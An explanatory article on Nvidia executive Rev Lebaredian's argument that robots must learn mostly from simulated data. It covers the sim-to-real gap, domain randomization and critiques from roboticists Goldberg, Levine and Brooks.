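# Rev Lebaredian on synthetic data and the sim-to-real gap in robot training

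## Who Rev Lebaredian is and how a simulator produces training data

Robots that learn their skills need examples, such as images with the objects marked, or records of movements and their results. Synthetic data are training examples generated by a computer rather than recorded in the world. Rev Lebaredian, who leads simulation work at the chip company Nvidia, argues that most of the data robots need will have to be synthetic, because gathering enough real data is too costly, slow and dangerous. He proposes producing synthetic data with physically based simulation, in which software uses physical laws to compute light, motion and contact in a virtual world. How far his argument holds depends largely on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in reality.

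### Lebaredian and Nvidia

Lebaredian worked in film before robotics. His visual effects work included *Mighty Joe Young* and *Stuart Little*, according to The TED AI Show's podcast interview *How AI robots learn just like babies* (2024). Nvidia's biography of him lists jobs at Warner Brothers Digital and Disney Dream Quest Images, then his own company, Steamboat Software. The biography says he joined Nvidia in 2002, but in the December 2024 interview he said he had joined 23 years earlier, or about 2001. He hoped to produce film-quality imagery fast enough for video games. In 2024 he was vice president of Omniverse and simulation technology. He is now vice president of physical AI simulation, where "physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. He spoke under that title at an Nvidia conference in Washington on 1 December 2026, according to Kwon's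 *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"* (2026).

Nvidia stands to gain if people accept his argument. It sells the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large simulations, as well as supplying simulation software, some of it open source, that it designs around its own chips. Lebaredian told the podcast that doubling the size of the computer doubles the hours of simulation, so a customer who wants more synthetic data has a reason to buy more hardware. Robots, cars and drones still bring in a small share of Nvidia's revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Physical AI w/ Nvidia's Long Game in Robots, Cars & More*, cites Wall Street Journal figures of about $10 billion a year from them, against roughly $303 billion in total revenue over the preceding year. Lebaredian hopes for much more, and in the interview he described robotics as the bridge between computing and physical industries worth $100 trillion.

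Nvidia's simulation software comes in layers. The base is Omniverse, which Lebaredian calls a kind of "operating system" for the company's simulation technology. It stores a virtual scene in a shared format, OpenUSD, and connects the scene to a physics engine, which computes motion and contact, and to a renderer, which computes images by tracing rays of light. Isaac Sim is the robot simulator Nvidia built on Omniverse. Omniverse Replicator generates datasets by varying a scene and writing out sensor images with their labels. Nvidia announced Replicator on 9 November 2021 with two first applications, one in Isaac Sim and one in DRIVE Sim, Nvidia's simulator for self-driving cars (Nvidia, 2021). Isaac Lab runs on Isaac Sim and organizes the training of policies, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into actions. Nvidia presented version 3.0 of Isaac Lab in November 2026. *Practice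 Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a shift in the research around Isaac Lab from locomotion, moving the body, to manipulation, handling objects with grippers or hands.

### Labelled images

A simulator can produce images that are already labelled. An engineer or a script assembles a scene from digital objects, such as a table, some tools and a lamp. Each object has a shape, a material that determines how it reflects light, and a tag that names it. The software moves the tools or changes the lamp, a virtual camera renders the result, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Because the software already has each object's position, shape and tag, it can save exact labels with each image. Nvidia's *Isaac Lab* (2025) lists the outputs the renderer can produce alongside the colour image, including the distance to each visible surface, the direction the surface faces and the class of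 object at each pixel.

A neural network then trains on the pairs. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used simple pairs, each made up of a rendered image of a tabletop and the coordinates of one object's centre of mass. The network predicted the coordinates from the image, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to reduce the error.

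Human annotators could not produce some of these labels. Nvidia's post on Replicator for DRIVE Sim gives the example of a pedestrian who walks behind a car. An annotator cannot outline someone who is hidden in real footage, but the simulator has the pedestrian's position throughout. However, the labels are exact only for the simulated scene. Some pipelines pass the rendered image through a generative model to make it look more realistic. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory warns in *Physical AI* (2026) that such a model may move a handle by a few centimetres without changing the label, so the label for where to grasp is no longer correct.

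### Practice in a virtual world

Robots can also practice in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a number that the program computes from how well the policy is doing. On The TED AI Show, Lebaredian gives the example of a robot whose goal is to stand up. It starts out unable to stand and makes millions of attempts.

*Isaac Lab* describes what happens at each step. The policy outputs an action, and a model of the motors turns the action into forces at the joints. The physics engine advances the virtual world by a few small increments of time. The program then computes the reward, checks whether the attempt has ended (for example, because the robot fell over), resets any copy of the world where it has, and passes new sensor readings to the policy. The learning algorithm uses batches of these steps to adjust the policy so that actions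 that led to more reward become more likely.

The GPU runs this loop in thousands of copies of the world at once. Nvidia's engineers used eight GPUs and 16,384 copies to train a simulated hand and arm to grasp and lift objects. The training ran at over 900,000 steps a second, including the time for both physics and learning, but it used no cameras. When a policy needs images, rendering usually takes most of the computing time. Isaac Lab saves some of that time by drawing the views of many cameras as tiles of one large picture, which makes them slightly less realistic.

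Simulation also allows exact resets. An engineer can restore a saved moment, change only the friction, and see whether the robot still succeeds, which no one can do in a real kitchen. *Physical AI* cautions that the result describes only the simulator until someone has checked it against real-world measurements. Reinforcement learning can worsen this problem by rewarding a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors, such as objects that sink slightly into one another.

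### Recording real robots instead

The main alternative is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Imitation learning then trains a policy to copy these demonstrations. The physics in the data is real, but collecting each hour of it requires a robot and an operator. According to *Physical AI*, 50 collectors at 13 institutions took a year to record the 76,000 runs in DROID, a large dataset.

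When a policy trained by copying makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation no demonstrator was in, where its next action is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* cites a theoretical result by Ross and Bagnell that if a copied policy errs with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrator encountered, the additional error over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the additional error. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a policy on the consequences of its own mistakes.

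Imitation learning can also use a simulated robot, which an operator can steer in Isaac Lab with a keyboard, a 3D mouse or a virtual-reality headset. A method called MimicGen multiplies the recordings. It cuts each demonstration into segments, shifts the segments to fit new object positions, joins them up again and keeps the runs that succeed in simulation. It turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000. The generated demonstrations contain only strategies that the human demonstrators had already used, and few examples of recovering from failure.

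### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

Let J be a policy's success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes its task. The sim-to-real gap is then

G = J_sim − J_real

where J_sim is the success rate in simulation and J_real the rate on the physical robot. To take an invented example, a policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey with several Nvidia co-authors, use a close relative of this formula. They measure expected reward instead of success, ignore the sign of the difference, and call the result the "performance gap". For them the "reality gap" is the mismatch between the two worlds themselves.

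A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. If it succeeds 20% of the time in both simulation and reality, its gap is zero. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the gap as the difference in real-world performance between the best possible policy and the trained one. If the best possible policy succeeded 95% of the time (again an invented figure), the 20% policy would have a gap of 75 percentage points. The number of real attempts used to estimate J_real also matters, because robot trials are slow and small samples give imprecise estimates. A 60% success rate over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

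The sim-to-real gap has several causes, which need different fixes. Nvidia's post on DRIVE Sim describes two that affect vision. The appearance gap is the pixel-level difference between simulated and real images, caused by flaws in the renderer, the camera model or the materials. The content gap arises when simulated scenes contain different things from real scenes, or a narrower range of them. For example, a simulated street lacks the dented cars and dirt found on real streets unless someone adds them.

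The dynamics gap covers motion, friction and contact. Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of it. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under a heavy load, weakening the motors. Contact is among the worst sources of the gap, because fast simulators use simple springs and idealized friction to approximate how real materials deform, stick and slip. One way to expose a dynamics gap is to record the commands sent to a real robot, replay them in the simulator and measure how much the two motions differ.

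A success rate can also mislead if the simulator's test of success is too lenient, and *Physical AI* treats this as a separate gap. For example, the simulator might count a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the real plug would fall out.

### Domain randomization

Engineers can shrink these gaps by improving the simulator, but they cannot remove them. With domain randomization, they leave the remaining error in place and vary the simulator's textures, lighting, layout or physics during training, so that the model learns what holds across all the variations. Tobin and colleagues applied it to images in 2017. For every training picture, they changed the textures of the table, floor, robot and objects, the number and position of the lights, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table. They also moved the virtual camera at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres.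 The textures were unrealistic plain colours, gradients and checker patterns. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might look to the model like "just another variation".

For a policy, the principle is to pick the one with the best average result. Write ξ for one complete collection of simulator settings (friction, masses, delays and so on) and p for the distribution from which the engineers draw them. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

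E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

which is the success rate of π averaged over the simulated worlds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three equally likely floors. Policy A succeeds 95% of the time on the first two and 20% on the third, an average of 70%. Policy B succeeds 80% of the time on all three. Domain randomization selects B. That gains 60 points if the real floor resembles the third, and it loses 15 if the real floor resembles one of the others.

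The average does not include a fourth kind of floor, so the method helps only if reality falls within or near the range of the simulated worlds. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states this condition formally, requiring that the distribution give the real world's settings a probability above zero. That requirement is weak in practice, and *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it. A range also cannot make up for a mechanism that the simulator lacks. For example, if the software does not model how a cable twists, changing the friction or mass settings will not add that behavior.

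Chen and colleagues proved how well the method can work when the condition holds. They assumed that one of the simulated worlds, not identified to the policy, matches the real one exactly, and that the robot can always get from any state to any other in a limited time. In the worst case, a policy could lose reward in proportion to H, the number of steps in the task. For a finite set of clearly distinguishable worlds, they showed that the best randomized policy loses only on the order of (log H)³, so the loss per step approaches zero as the task gets longer. The policy needs memory because it has to infer from recent experience which world it is in.

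A policy trained over a wider range so that it can cope with both ice and rubber tends to move cautiously on both. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking humanoid and measured how closely the robot kept to a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.27 with the wide one and 0.20 with a range in between, while sideways motion and turning hardly changed. For tasks that demand precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends first measuring the real robot's important properties as accurately as is practical, then randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty.

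## Lebaredian's case for simulated data

Lebaredian has made much the same argument since at least 2019. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Robots need huge amounts of data about the physical world, and the internet does not hold it.
2. Recording that data is slow and expensive, and sometimes dangerous or impossible.
3. People label recordings inaccurately, whereas a simulator labels its own output exactly.
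4. A simulator can produce more data whenever its owner adds computing power.
5. A simulator can match reality closely enough for robots to learn from it.
6. Therefore robots must get most of their data, or at least the data they cannot get elsewhere, from simulation.

Without premise 5, the argument would show only that simulated data is plentiful, cheap and safe, not that it is useful. Lebaredian treats accuracy as an engineering goal. In an early 2022 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?*, he said Nvidia was trying to simulate every relevant aspect of physics, from light to fluids. He said anyone who could do this accurately enough would gain "superpowers", such as predicting how a dropped phone will land.

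Lebaredian's slides for a 2019 talk at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, already included several of the other premises. In *Synthetic Data / AI*, he wrote that real data is expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that synthetic labels are automatic and accurate. When Nvidia launched Replicator in November 2021, he said in the press release that it allowed the company to create large, varied and accurate datasets. The rest of the release presented synthetic data as an addition to human-labeled real data, a more modest claim than his later ones. In December 2024, he told The TED AI Show that simulation was "the only way" to get all the data.

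### Why real data runs short

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. Lebaredian said on The TED AI Show that the internet mostly holds things that were easy to digitize, and the physical world was not one of them. In *How Nvidia plans to teach AI to live in the real world* (December 2025), Schweiger quotes him as saying that there is no "digital archive of physics". He thinks text helps robots a little, since it describes books on shelves and falling objects, but not enough. He told Rubloff, in *Interview with Rev Lebaredian*, that even text is finite, so AI needs a "renewable" source of data.

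Lebaredian made his fullest criticism of recording real-world data in a briefing for industry analysts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia* (2025), published in August, he said that capturing the data with sensors costs too much, takes too long and is often too dangerous. He also said that nobody can put enough of the right sensors into the physical world to get the accuracy robots need. That problem would remain even if recording were free and safe. For example, a camera that films a hand picking up a cup does not measure the force at each fingertip.

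Real data also takes time to label. One of the 2019 slides puts labelling at one minute per object. At that rate, 100,000 images with ten objects each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. On The TED AI Show, Lebaredian said that labelling real data needs "an army of humans" and that their labels will still be inaccurate. The argument applies mainly to vision, because a policy can copy teleoperated demonstrations without anyone outlining objects in images.

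In 2026, Lebaredian has emphasized computing power more than any other part of his argument. He had earlier told The TED AI Show that, with enough of it, a simulator could run millions of seconds for every real one. But more hours of simulation do not automatically bring more variety. When Rubloff asked which single problem in simulation he would solve, Lebaredian chose building a complete 3D world automatically from sensor data. He said current methods of capturing a scene produce something closer to images than to the detailed worlds a simulator needs, with volumes, materials and physics. Until someone solves that problem, people or scripts still have to supply different virtual kitchens, even if a bigger computer can run a robot through each one many more times.

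### How far the danger argument reaches

The argument that real data is dangerous to collect is strongest for accidents. On The TED AI Show, Lebaredian gave the example of a car that must learn to notice a child running across the street in any city, light or weather. Recording this would mean sending real children in front of real cars, which he called unethical and impossibly tedious. He also described the same scene under falling volcanic ash, which no film crew could arrange. A carmaker could use a dummy or wait for its fleet to record near misses, but neither would cover every combination of city, light and weather.

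Danger is also a good reason to avoid trial and error on real hardware. A robot that learns to stand by reinforcement learning will fall many times, and a fall can damage the robot or hurt someone nearby. Lebaredian's own objection was that real-world trial and error is too slow. If each attempt takes ten seconds, a million attempts take 116 days without a break.

Teleoperated demonstrations are much less dangerous because a person controls the robot and can stop it. Many of the tasks people demonstrate, such as folding a towel, would hurt nobody if they went wrong, though others, such as handling hot oil or lifting a patient, could. Lebaredian's objection is that demonstrations produce too little data. In The Robot Report's *NVIDIA works with global robotics leaders to make physical AI a reality* (2026), he says that "we can't capture enough human-scale data from demonstration". That limit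 depends on cost, so cheaper robots would weaken the objection, as would working robots that log data on the job, but neither would make it acceptable to drive at a child to collect data.

The distinction matters more as research moves from walking to handling objects. Docca's examples of the newer tasks are aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small components. A failed attempt at one of these might only bend a connector, so the case for simulation has to rest mostly on speed, cost and accuracy.

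### Two strengths of the claim

Lebaredian gives a stronger and a weaker version of his conclusion, sometimes in the same conversation. He told The TED AI Show that simulation was "the only way" to get all the data, but later said he believed that "a lot, if not, most" of it would come from simulation. He returned to the stronger version in 2025, when, according to SiliconANGLE, he told analysts that simulation is the only way.

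Lebaredian's phrase "the only way" probably means that some of the training data must be simulated, not all of it, since he also wants robots to learn from text, images and video. To support even this weaker claim, researchers would have to show that policies trained without simulation stop improving before they become useful, however much real data could feasibly be gathered. One capable general-purpose robot trained entirely on real recordings would refute it. Lebaredian instead argues by elimination that the alternatives are too small, too expensive or too dangerous, which leaves simulation. This argument is convincing for staged accidents, but the high cost of demonstrations today does not establish that there is no other way to train robots.

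The weaker claim is about simulation's share of the data, and a developer could make it true by generating more simulated hours, even if they contributed little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy trained on 9,900 simulated hours and 100 real ones succeeds in 80% of real attempts. It succeeds in 70% without the simulated hours and 30% without the real ones. Although 99% of the data is simulated, the policy depends more on the real 1%. Co-training, which means training one policy on a mixture of simulated and real data, would provide better evidence if researchers then removed each kind in turn and measured how much the policy's success rate fell. They would also need to compare simulated data with recordings from real robots, because Lebaredian's weaker statement contrasts simulation only with "what happens to be on the internet".

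### World models

The claim is less clear when Lebaredian talks about world models. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop. Nvidia's family of world models is called Cosmos. In Calcalist's *Inside Nvidia's quest to build AI that understands physics*, Lebaredian contrasts these models with classical simulators, which use physical equations, need enormous computing power and still give only estimates. A developer can show a world model a picture of a sunny road and ask for the same road in snow.

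Lebaredian told Calcalist that the training data for world models comes mainly from video, and that there is enough video online to construct basic models of physics. He said textbooks add some information, and simpler simulators supply the speeds and positions of objects. His reliance on online video is in tension with the premise that the internet lacks physical data, though both can be true, since he also says that video does not contain all the necessary information. For example, a film of someone lifting a box does not directly record how heavy the box is. But he uses "simulation" for both equation-based simulators and world models. If data from a world model counts as simulated, much of the simulated data ultimately comes from recordings of the real world, and the claim that simulation is the only way is much less striking.

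Nvidia moved further in this direction in March 2026, when it announced Cosmos 3, which Lebaredian said "unifies vision, reasoning, action, and simulation". According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), the model can generate a robot's joint angles, gripper positions and trajectories as well as video. Nvidia also announced a "data factory", a design for a data pipeline that other developers can copy. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem*, Cosmos software selects the raw data, produces variations on it and checks their quality.

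Lebaredian's slogan for this was "compute is data". In GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more*, he says success in physical AI depends on being able to generate massive amounts of data. In The Decoder's reading, spending on computing would replace the size of a carmaker's fleet as the limit on progress. However, the pipeline still needs real data to start from. In the Nvidia blog post *Into the Omniverse*, McDiarmid describes it as producing varied datasets "from limited real-world inputs". (The post also says real-world data is "no longer the moat", but that is Nvidia's wording, not Lebaredian's.) If a world model has learned something false about how objects move, extra computing power will produce more examples of the same mistake.

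### Accuracy and randomization

Lebaredian told The TED AI Show that physical accuracy was "the key thing". If the simulator does not match the real world, he said, robots will learn the wrong laws of physics. He contrasted this with his film work, where artists add lights and break physical laws to make a scene more exciting. In the December 2025 version that Schweiger quotes, Lebaredian set a looser standard, requiring only "a world similar enough to reality" for the AI to work safely in it.

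Lebaredian said less about what to do when the simulator is wrong. The show's host, Bilawal Sidhu, described a chasm between simulation and the real world and asked what else Nvidia was building to cross it. Lebaredian answered by explaining reinforcement learning, comparing robots to babies who drop their food to see what happens and giving the example of the robot that learns to stand. When Sidhu added that the result still works in a real robot, Lebaredian said "That's exactly right" and moved on to how simulation grows with computing power. This does not explain how a robot crosses the gap, because more practice in a simulator does not correct the simulator's errors. At the end of the episode, after the interview, Sidhu himself predicted that the gap will keep closing.

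In his 2019 slides, Lebaredian also presents domain randomization as a way to "explore the gap" with random cars, textures and camera positions. Randomization trains the policy to cope with the simulator's errors, rather than reducing those errors by making the physics more accurate.

Take a gripper that has to lift a 1-kilogram box between two fingers. The box weighs 9.8 newtons and friction at both fingertips must hold it up, so each finger has to press with a force of at least

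N = 9.8 / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip. Suppose the real μ is 0.4 but the simulator uses 0.6. The policy learns that 8.2 newtons is enough, and it drops the real box, which needs 12.3. To fix this through accuracy, an engineer measures the box and corrects the simulator, and the policy learns to press with 12.3 newtons. To fix it through randomization, the engineer varies μ between 0.3 and 0.7 during training. A policy that uses one fixed force must then press with 16.3 newtons to hold the box at every setting. It will hold the real box even though nobody measured the friction, and it will also hold a dustier, more slippery one. But if the box is a carton that collapses at 15 newtons, the randomized policy will crush it.

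Premise 5 is therefore stricter than necessary to support the conclusion. With randomization, a rough match can be enough if a cautious policy can still do the task. A policy must tolerate some mismatch anyway, because conditions change. In a September press release, NVIDIA (2025) quotes Lebaredian as saying that humanoids must act safely in "an unpredictable world", and no single setting for friction or light can match such a world. When a task leaves little room for caution, as with the carton, Lebaredian does need the accuracy he asks for, and researchers dispute whether simulators can model contact that well.

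### Testing before deployment

Lebaredian also wants developers to use simulation for testing. His 2019 slides already mentioned validation, or checking that a model works. In the 2025 briefing he said developers should test a robot's AI for millions of hours, and self-driving software for millions of miles, before releasing it. TechTarget's *How simulations and digital twins are advancing robotics* reports that at GTC in March 2026 he described separate computers for training, testing and running the robot's "brain". According to Kwon, Deepu Talla, who leads robotics at Nvidia, made a similar case in November 2026. Talla said that putting a robot straight into a factory can cause collisions, broken equipment and accidents, whereas engineers can try thousands of situations at once in a virtual copy.

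The danger argument works well for testing, because testers look for failures. But testing relies on premise 5 as much as training does. If a developer tests the gripper in the simulator that trained it, with μ still at 0.6, a grip force of 8.2 newtons will pass every time.

Rubloff asked Lebaredian how anyone can know when a simulation has covered enough situations. Lebaredian replied that real-world testing has the same problem, since a company with a fleet of cars does not know which rare events its cars have not yet encountered. Once such an event has happened, engineers can recreate it in a simulator and prepare for it. He also pointed to Foretellix, a company with roots in chip testing, which has developed a formal language for describing test scenarios and measuring how many of them the tests have covered. His answer is reasonable about coverage, but it does not establish whether the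 simulator gets the physics of each scenario right. Real-world data also remains important, because an accident that nobody foresaw may have to happen on a real road before anyone thinks to simulate it.

Lebaredian relies on human oversight as well as testing for safety. When Sidhu asked what could go wrong with AI in the physical world, he said a human in the process must always be able to turn the machine off, and nothing should happen without people's knowledge and permission. He described the cleaning robots at Nvidia's headquarters, which go at night to the areas where the building's sensors have detected people. He said someone should watch a system like that and be able to pause it. This safeguard can work even if the simulator got the physics wrong, but it suits a cleaning robot better than a car, which may hit a child before anyone can press a button.

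## What robotics researchers say about the claim

Most robotics researchers who have taken a side on simulated data discuss simulation in general, not Lebaredian. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to responding to Nvidia. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he lists Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, among people who are "completely sold" on the view that data is all humanoid robots need, but he does not mention Lebaredian.

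In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) agrees with Lebaredian that robots are short of data and that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. But he calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Goldberg has a commercial interest of his own, as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines learn from data they collect on the job.

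### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg measures the data shortage in years. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. (As a rough check, reading 13 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without sleep, takes about 99,000 years.) In August 2025, the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of video and motor positions, which many people and robots had spent most of a year recording. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

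More deployed robots would shorten the wait for real-world data. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, says that with a million robots deployed, the problem would be deciding how much data to throw out.

On The TED AI Show, Lebaredian mentioned simulating "millions of seconds" per real second, which the table below counts as one million. Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at Nvidia, put the figure at 10,000 in Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab*. The developers of Genesis, an open-source simulator, claimed 430,000, according to OODA Loop's *New physics sim trains robots 430,000 times faster than reality*.

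| How the data is produced | Years of data per calendar year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation at the rate Goldberg gives | 1 | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 real robots, eight hours a day | 3,333 | 30 years |
| 1 million real robots, eight hours a day | 333,333 | under 4 months |
| Simulation at Fan's speed | 10,000 | 10 years |
| Simulation at the speed claimed for Genesis | 430,000 | 85 days |
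| Simulation at Lebaredian's speed | 1,000,000 | 37 days |

Goldberg's estimate of how much robot training data exists already looks too low. In The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics*, an Nvidia researcher says that models such as GR00T have a few million hours of teleoperation data. If that means three million hours, or about 340 years, the gap would be a factor of about 300 instead of 100,000.

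The target is also a guess, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs hours of reading. Goldberg expects robots to need more, because he thinks physical skills are more complex. They might need less, since developers can start from a model that has already learned from text and images on the web.

### What an extra hour is worth

The table counts every hour as equal, but the number of hours doesn't measure variety or accuracy. Goldberg points out that thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, mostly repeating the same weld or coat of paint. Levine says a model has little left to learn from some repetitive tasks after a few hours.

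A simple statistical model separates the effects. Imagine that a robot has to learn the average force needed to open a kitchen drawer, and that it practises in k simulated kitchens, pulling one drawer n times in each. The expected squared error of its estimate is

b² + B²/k + W²/(kn)

where b is the simulator's systematic error, B is the spread between drawers in different kitchens, and W is the spread between pulls on the same drawer. Let b be 3 newtons and let B and W each be 10. With 10 kitchens and 100 pulls in each, the typical error is 4.4 newtons. Raising the number of pulls to a million per kitchen leaves it at 4.4. Spreading the original 1,000 pulls over 1,000 kitchens cuts it to 3.0.

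Faster computers mainly raise n, not k, and Fan lists a lack of diversity among simulation's weaknesses. Neither n nor k affects b, so the error cannot fall below 3 newtons unless someone compares the simulated drawers with real ones.

### Why contact is hard to simulate

Goldberg objects to simulated manipulation because of this systematic error. When a gripper handles an object, edges and surfaces make and break contact, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. Engineers struggle to measure any of these, so the simulated motion can look right but be physically wrong. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

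Such a small error matters because contact forces change quickly with distance. Suppose a soft fingertip pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression. The gripper in the earlier example needed 12.3 newtons from each finger to hold its box. If the robot learns finger positions that give 13 newtons in simulation, but the real box is half a millimetre narrower on each side, the force drops to 8 newtons and the box falls. The failure is abrupt because friction holds an object in place until the load exceeds its limit.

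Aljalbout and colleagues add that friction changes with sliding speed, and that simplified contact models can produce unstable grasps or internal forces that do not exist. Even careful measurement may not identify the right settings. Their example is a robot pushing a block across a table, where high mass and high friction both increase the resistance. At constant speed, the force needed is the coefficient of friction times the block's weight. A 1-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.6 and a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.3 both take 5.9 newtons to push. A simulator with the wrong pair of values would match the pushing force but get the weight wrong by a factor of two when the robot lifted the block.

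Smaller time steps make the physics more accurate but take more computing time, so the highest speeds in the table are unlikely to apply to the most accurate simulations of contact.

The difficulty extends beyond hands to walking. Edwards reports in *Between two worlds* that Goldberg told Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025 that simulation transfers well to real drones, but that rough or sandy ground, ice and wet pavements are harder. A walking robot depends on friction under its feet, which a drone in flight does not.

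Nvidia has partly conceded the point. It is developing a physics engine called Newton with Disney and Google DeepMind, and Huang said robots need one designed for "very fine-grained rigid and soft bodies" so they can be trained in touch and fine motor skills. Nvidia expects better engineering to solve the problem, but Goldberg calls physically accurate simulation of manipulation a "Grand Challenge" and does not base his plans on a solution.

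### Robots that collect data at work

Goldberg would rather put real robots to work now and train on the data they record. Today's learned policies are seldom reliable enough for customers, so he would combine them with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the job into modules, such as locating an object or planning a collision-free path, and use geometry and physics for the ones they understand well. They can test, repair or replace each module separately. Once the robot is useful enough to sell, data from its daily work improves it and helps it learn related skills.

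Goldberg's main example is Ambi. Over four years its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators step in. Ambi used the data to help develop a machine that stacks packages, which is a very different task from sorting them. Goldberg also cites Waymo, whose robotaxis record data as they carry passengers.

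This plan weakens Lebaredian's argument by elimination, because customers help pay for the recordings. But Ambi averaged 5.5 years of data per calendar year, and at that rate, closing Goldberg's gap would take 18,000 years. Ambi's stacking machine lifts boxes with suction cups, so its recordings contain little information about using fingers. A robot also has to be able to do a job before it can collect data while doing it, which is why Goldberg proposes starting with narrow tasks and expanding gradually. He accepts that general-purpose models will eventually overtake conventional engineering.

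### Levine's case for real data first

Levine disputes the premise that real data is too expensive, saying in the 2026 interview that collecting it is "not actually that costly" by industrial standards and no harder than building a house or a bridge. He thinks researchers overestimate the difficulty because they don't enjoy the work. Physical Intelligence has committed to collecting real data, so Levine has as much at stake in it as Lebaredian has in simulation.

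He does not reject simulation, but he argues that a model must become good at using real data before it can benefit much from simulated data. He points to language models, which now learn from a lot of synthetic text but started with a large amount of real text.

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel asked why robots gain less from simulators than pilots do. Levine replied that a pilot in a simulator knows the goal is to fly a real aircraft full of passengers, while a model trained on both simulated and real data has no such goal and learns each as a task in its own right. He compared the model to a person who sets out to master a flying video game and later ends up in a real cockpit. The game helps that person, but less than a simulator helps a trainee pilot. In 2026, he added that pilots can learn from unrealistic graphics because they already know how the real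 world works.

Patel suggested making real-world performance the training goal, so that the model would learn which simulated practice helps. Levine answered that this requires a way to train the model on the real task, which again requires real data. His argument is more convincing for general-purpose models than for single skills. Walking policies, for example, can learn in simulation without earlier grounding in real data, as Goldberg's concession implies.

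Levine's other argument is that experience a system creates for itself adds no new facts about the world. It lets the system rehearse and compare possible actions, but the facts have to come from outside. Information theory has a similar result, the data processing inequality. Let W be the world, D a set of recordings, and S the simulated experience from a model that learned only from D. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

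where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However much experience the model generates, it cannot reveal more about the world than the recordings did.

The best reply is that a physics simulator includes information that doesn't come from recordings. Engineers write in the laws of motion and enter measured masses, shapes and friction, all of which may add information the policy lacks. In the earlier box example, one friction measurement was enough to correct the policy's grip. Levine concedes that equations can give a robot new knowledge. He thinks learned models increasingly capture fine details better than hand-written equations, and those models learn from real experience.

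Practice is also more useful than the inequality implies. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet a player who has only read them plays badly. A policy may likewise need millions of attempts to learn a skill from the facts in a simulator.

Levine has also argued, in an essay on substitutes for real robot data, that stronger models make the problem worse. As a model gets better at distinguishing simulated data from real data, less of what it learns from one carries over to the other, and preventing it from distinguishing them makes the model weaker. One reader replied that simulators might improve fast enough that models still couldn't tell the difference, and asked for an experiment to demonstrate the harm. Another compared simulation to tennis drills, which build most of a player's skill before they face strong opponents. Levine's brief public reply addressed neither point.

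### Touch, and the limits of recordings

Rodney Brooks, a veteran MIT roboticist, criticizes the recordings themselves in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record, store and replay them. Nobody can yet do the same for touch. He describes an experiment in which a person took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, then about four times as long with numbed fingertips.

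Brooks is writing about humanoid companies that train on video and teleoperation, not about simulation. He has a competing business, Robust.AI, which builds wheeled warehouse robots. His argument supports Lebaredian's complaint that cameras miss much of what a robot needs. A simulator can compute a force at every fingertip, but without good recordings of real touch, engineers have little to check those forces against.

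Some tasks may depend less on touch than Brooks suggests. He cites 15 chores that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as tests for humanoids. In the 2026 interview, Levine says Physical Intelligence managed almost all of them with its existing model and a little extra data. He says the model works from camera images. He gives no success rates, and says that a robot that drops one sandwich in ten also has to know how to clean the floor.

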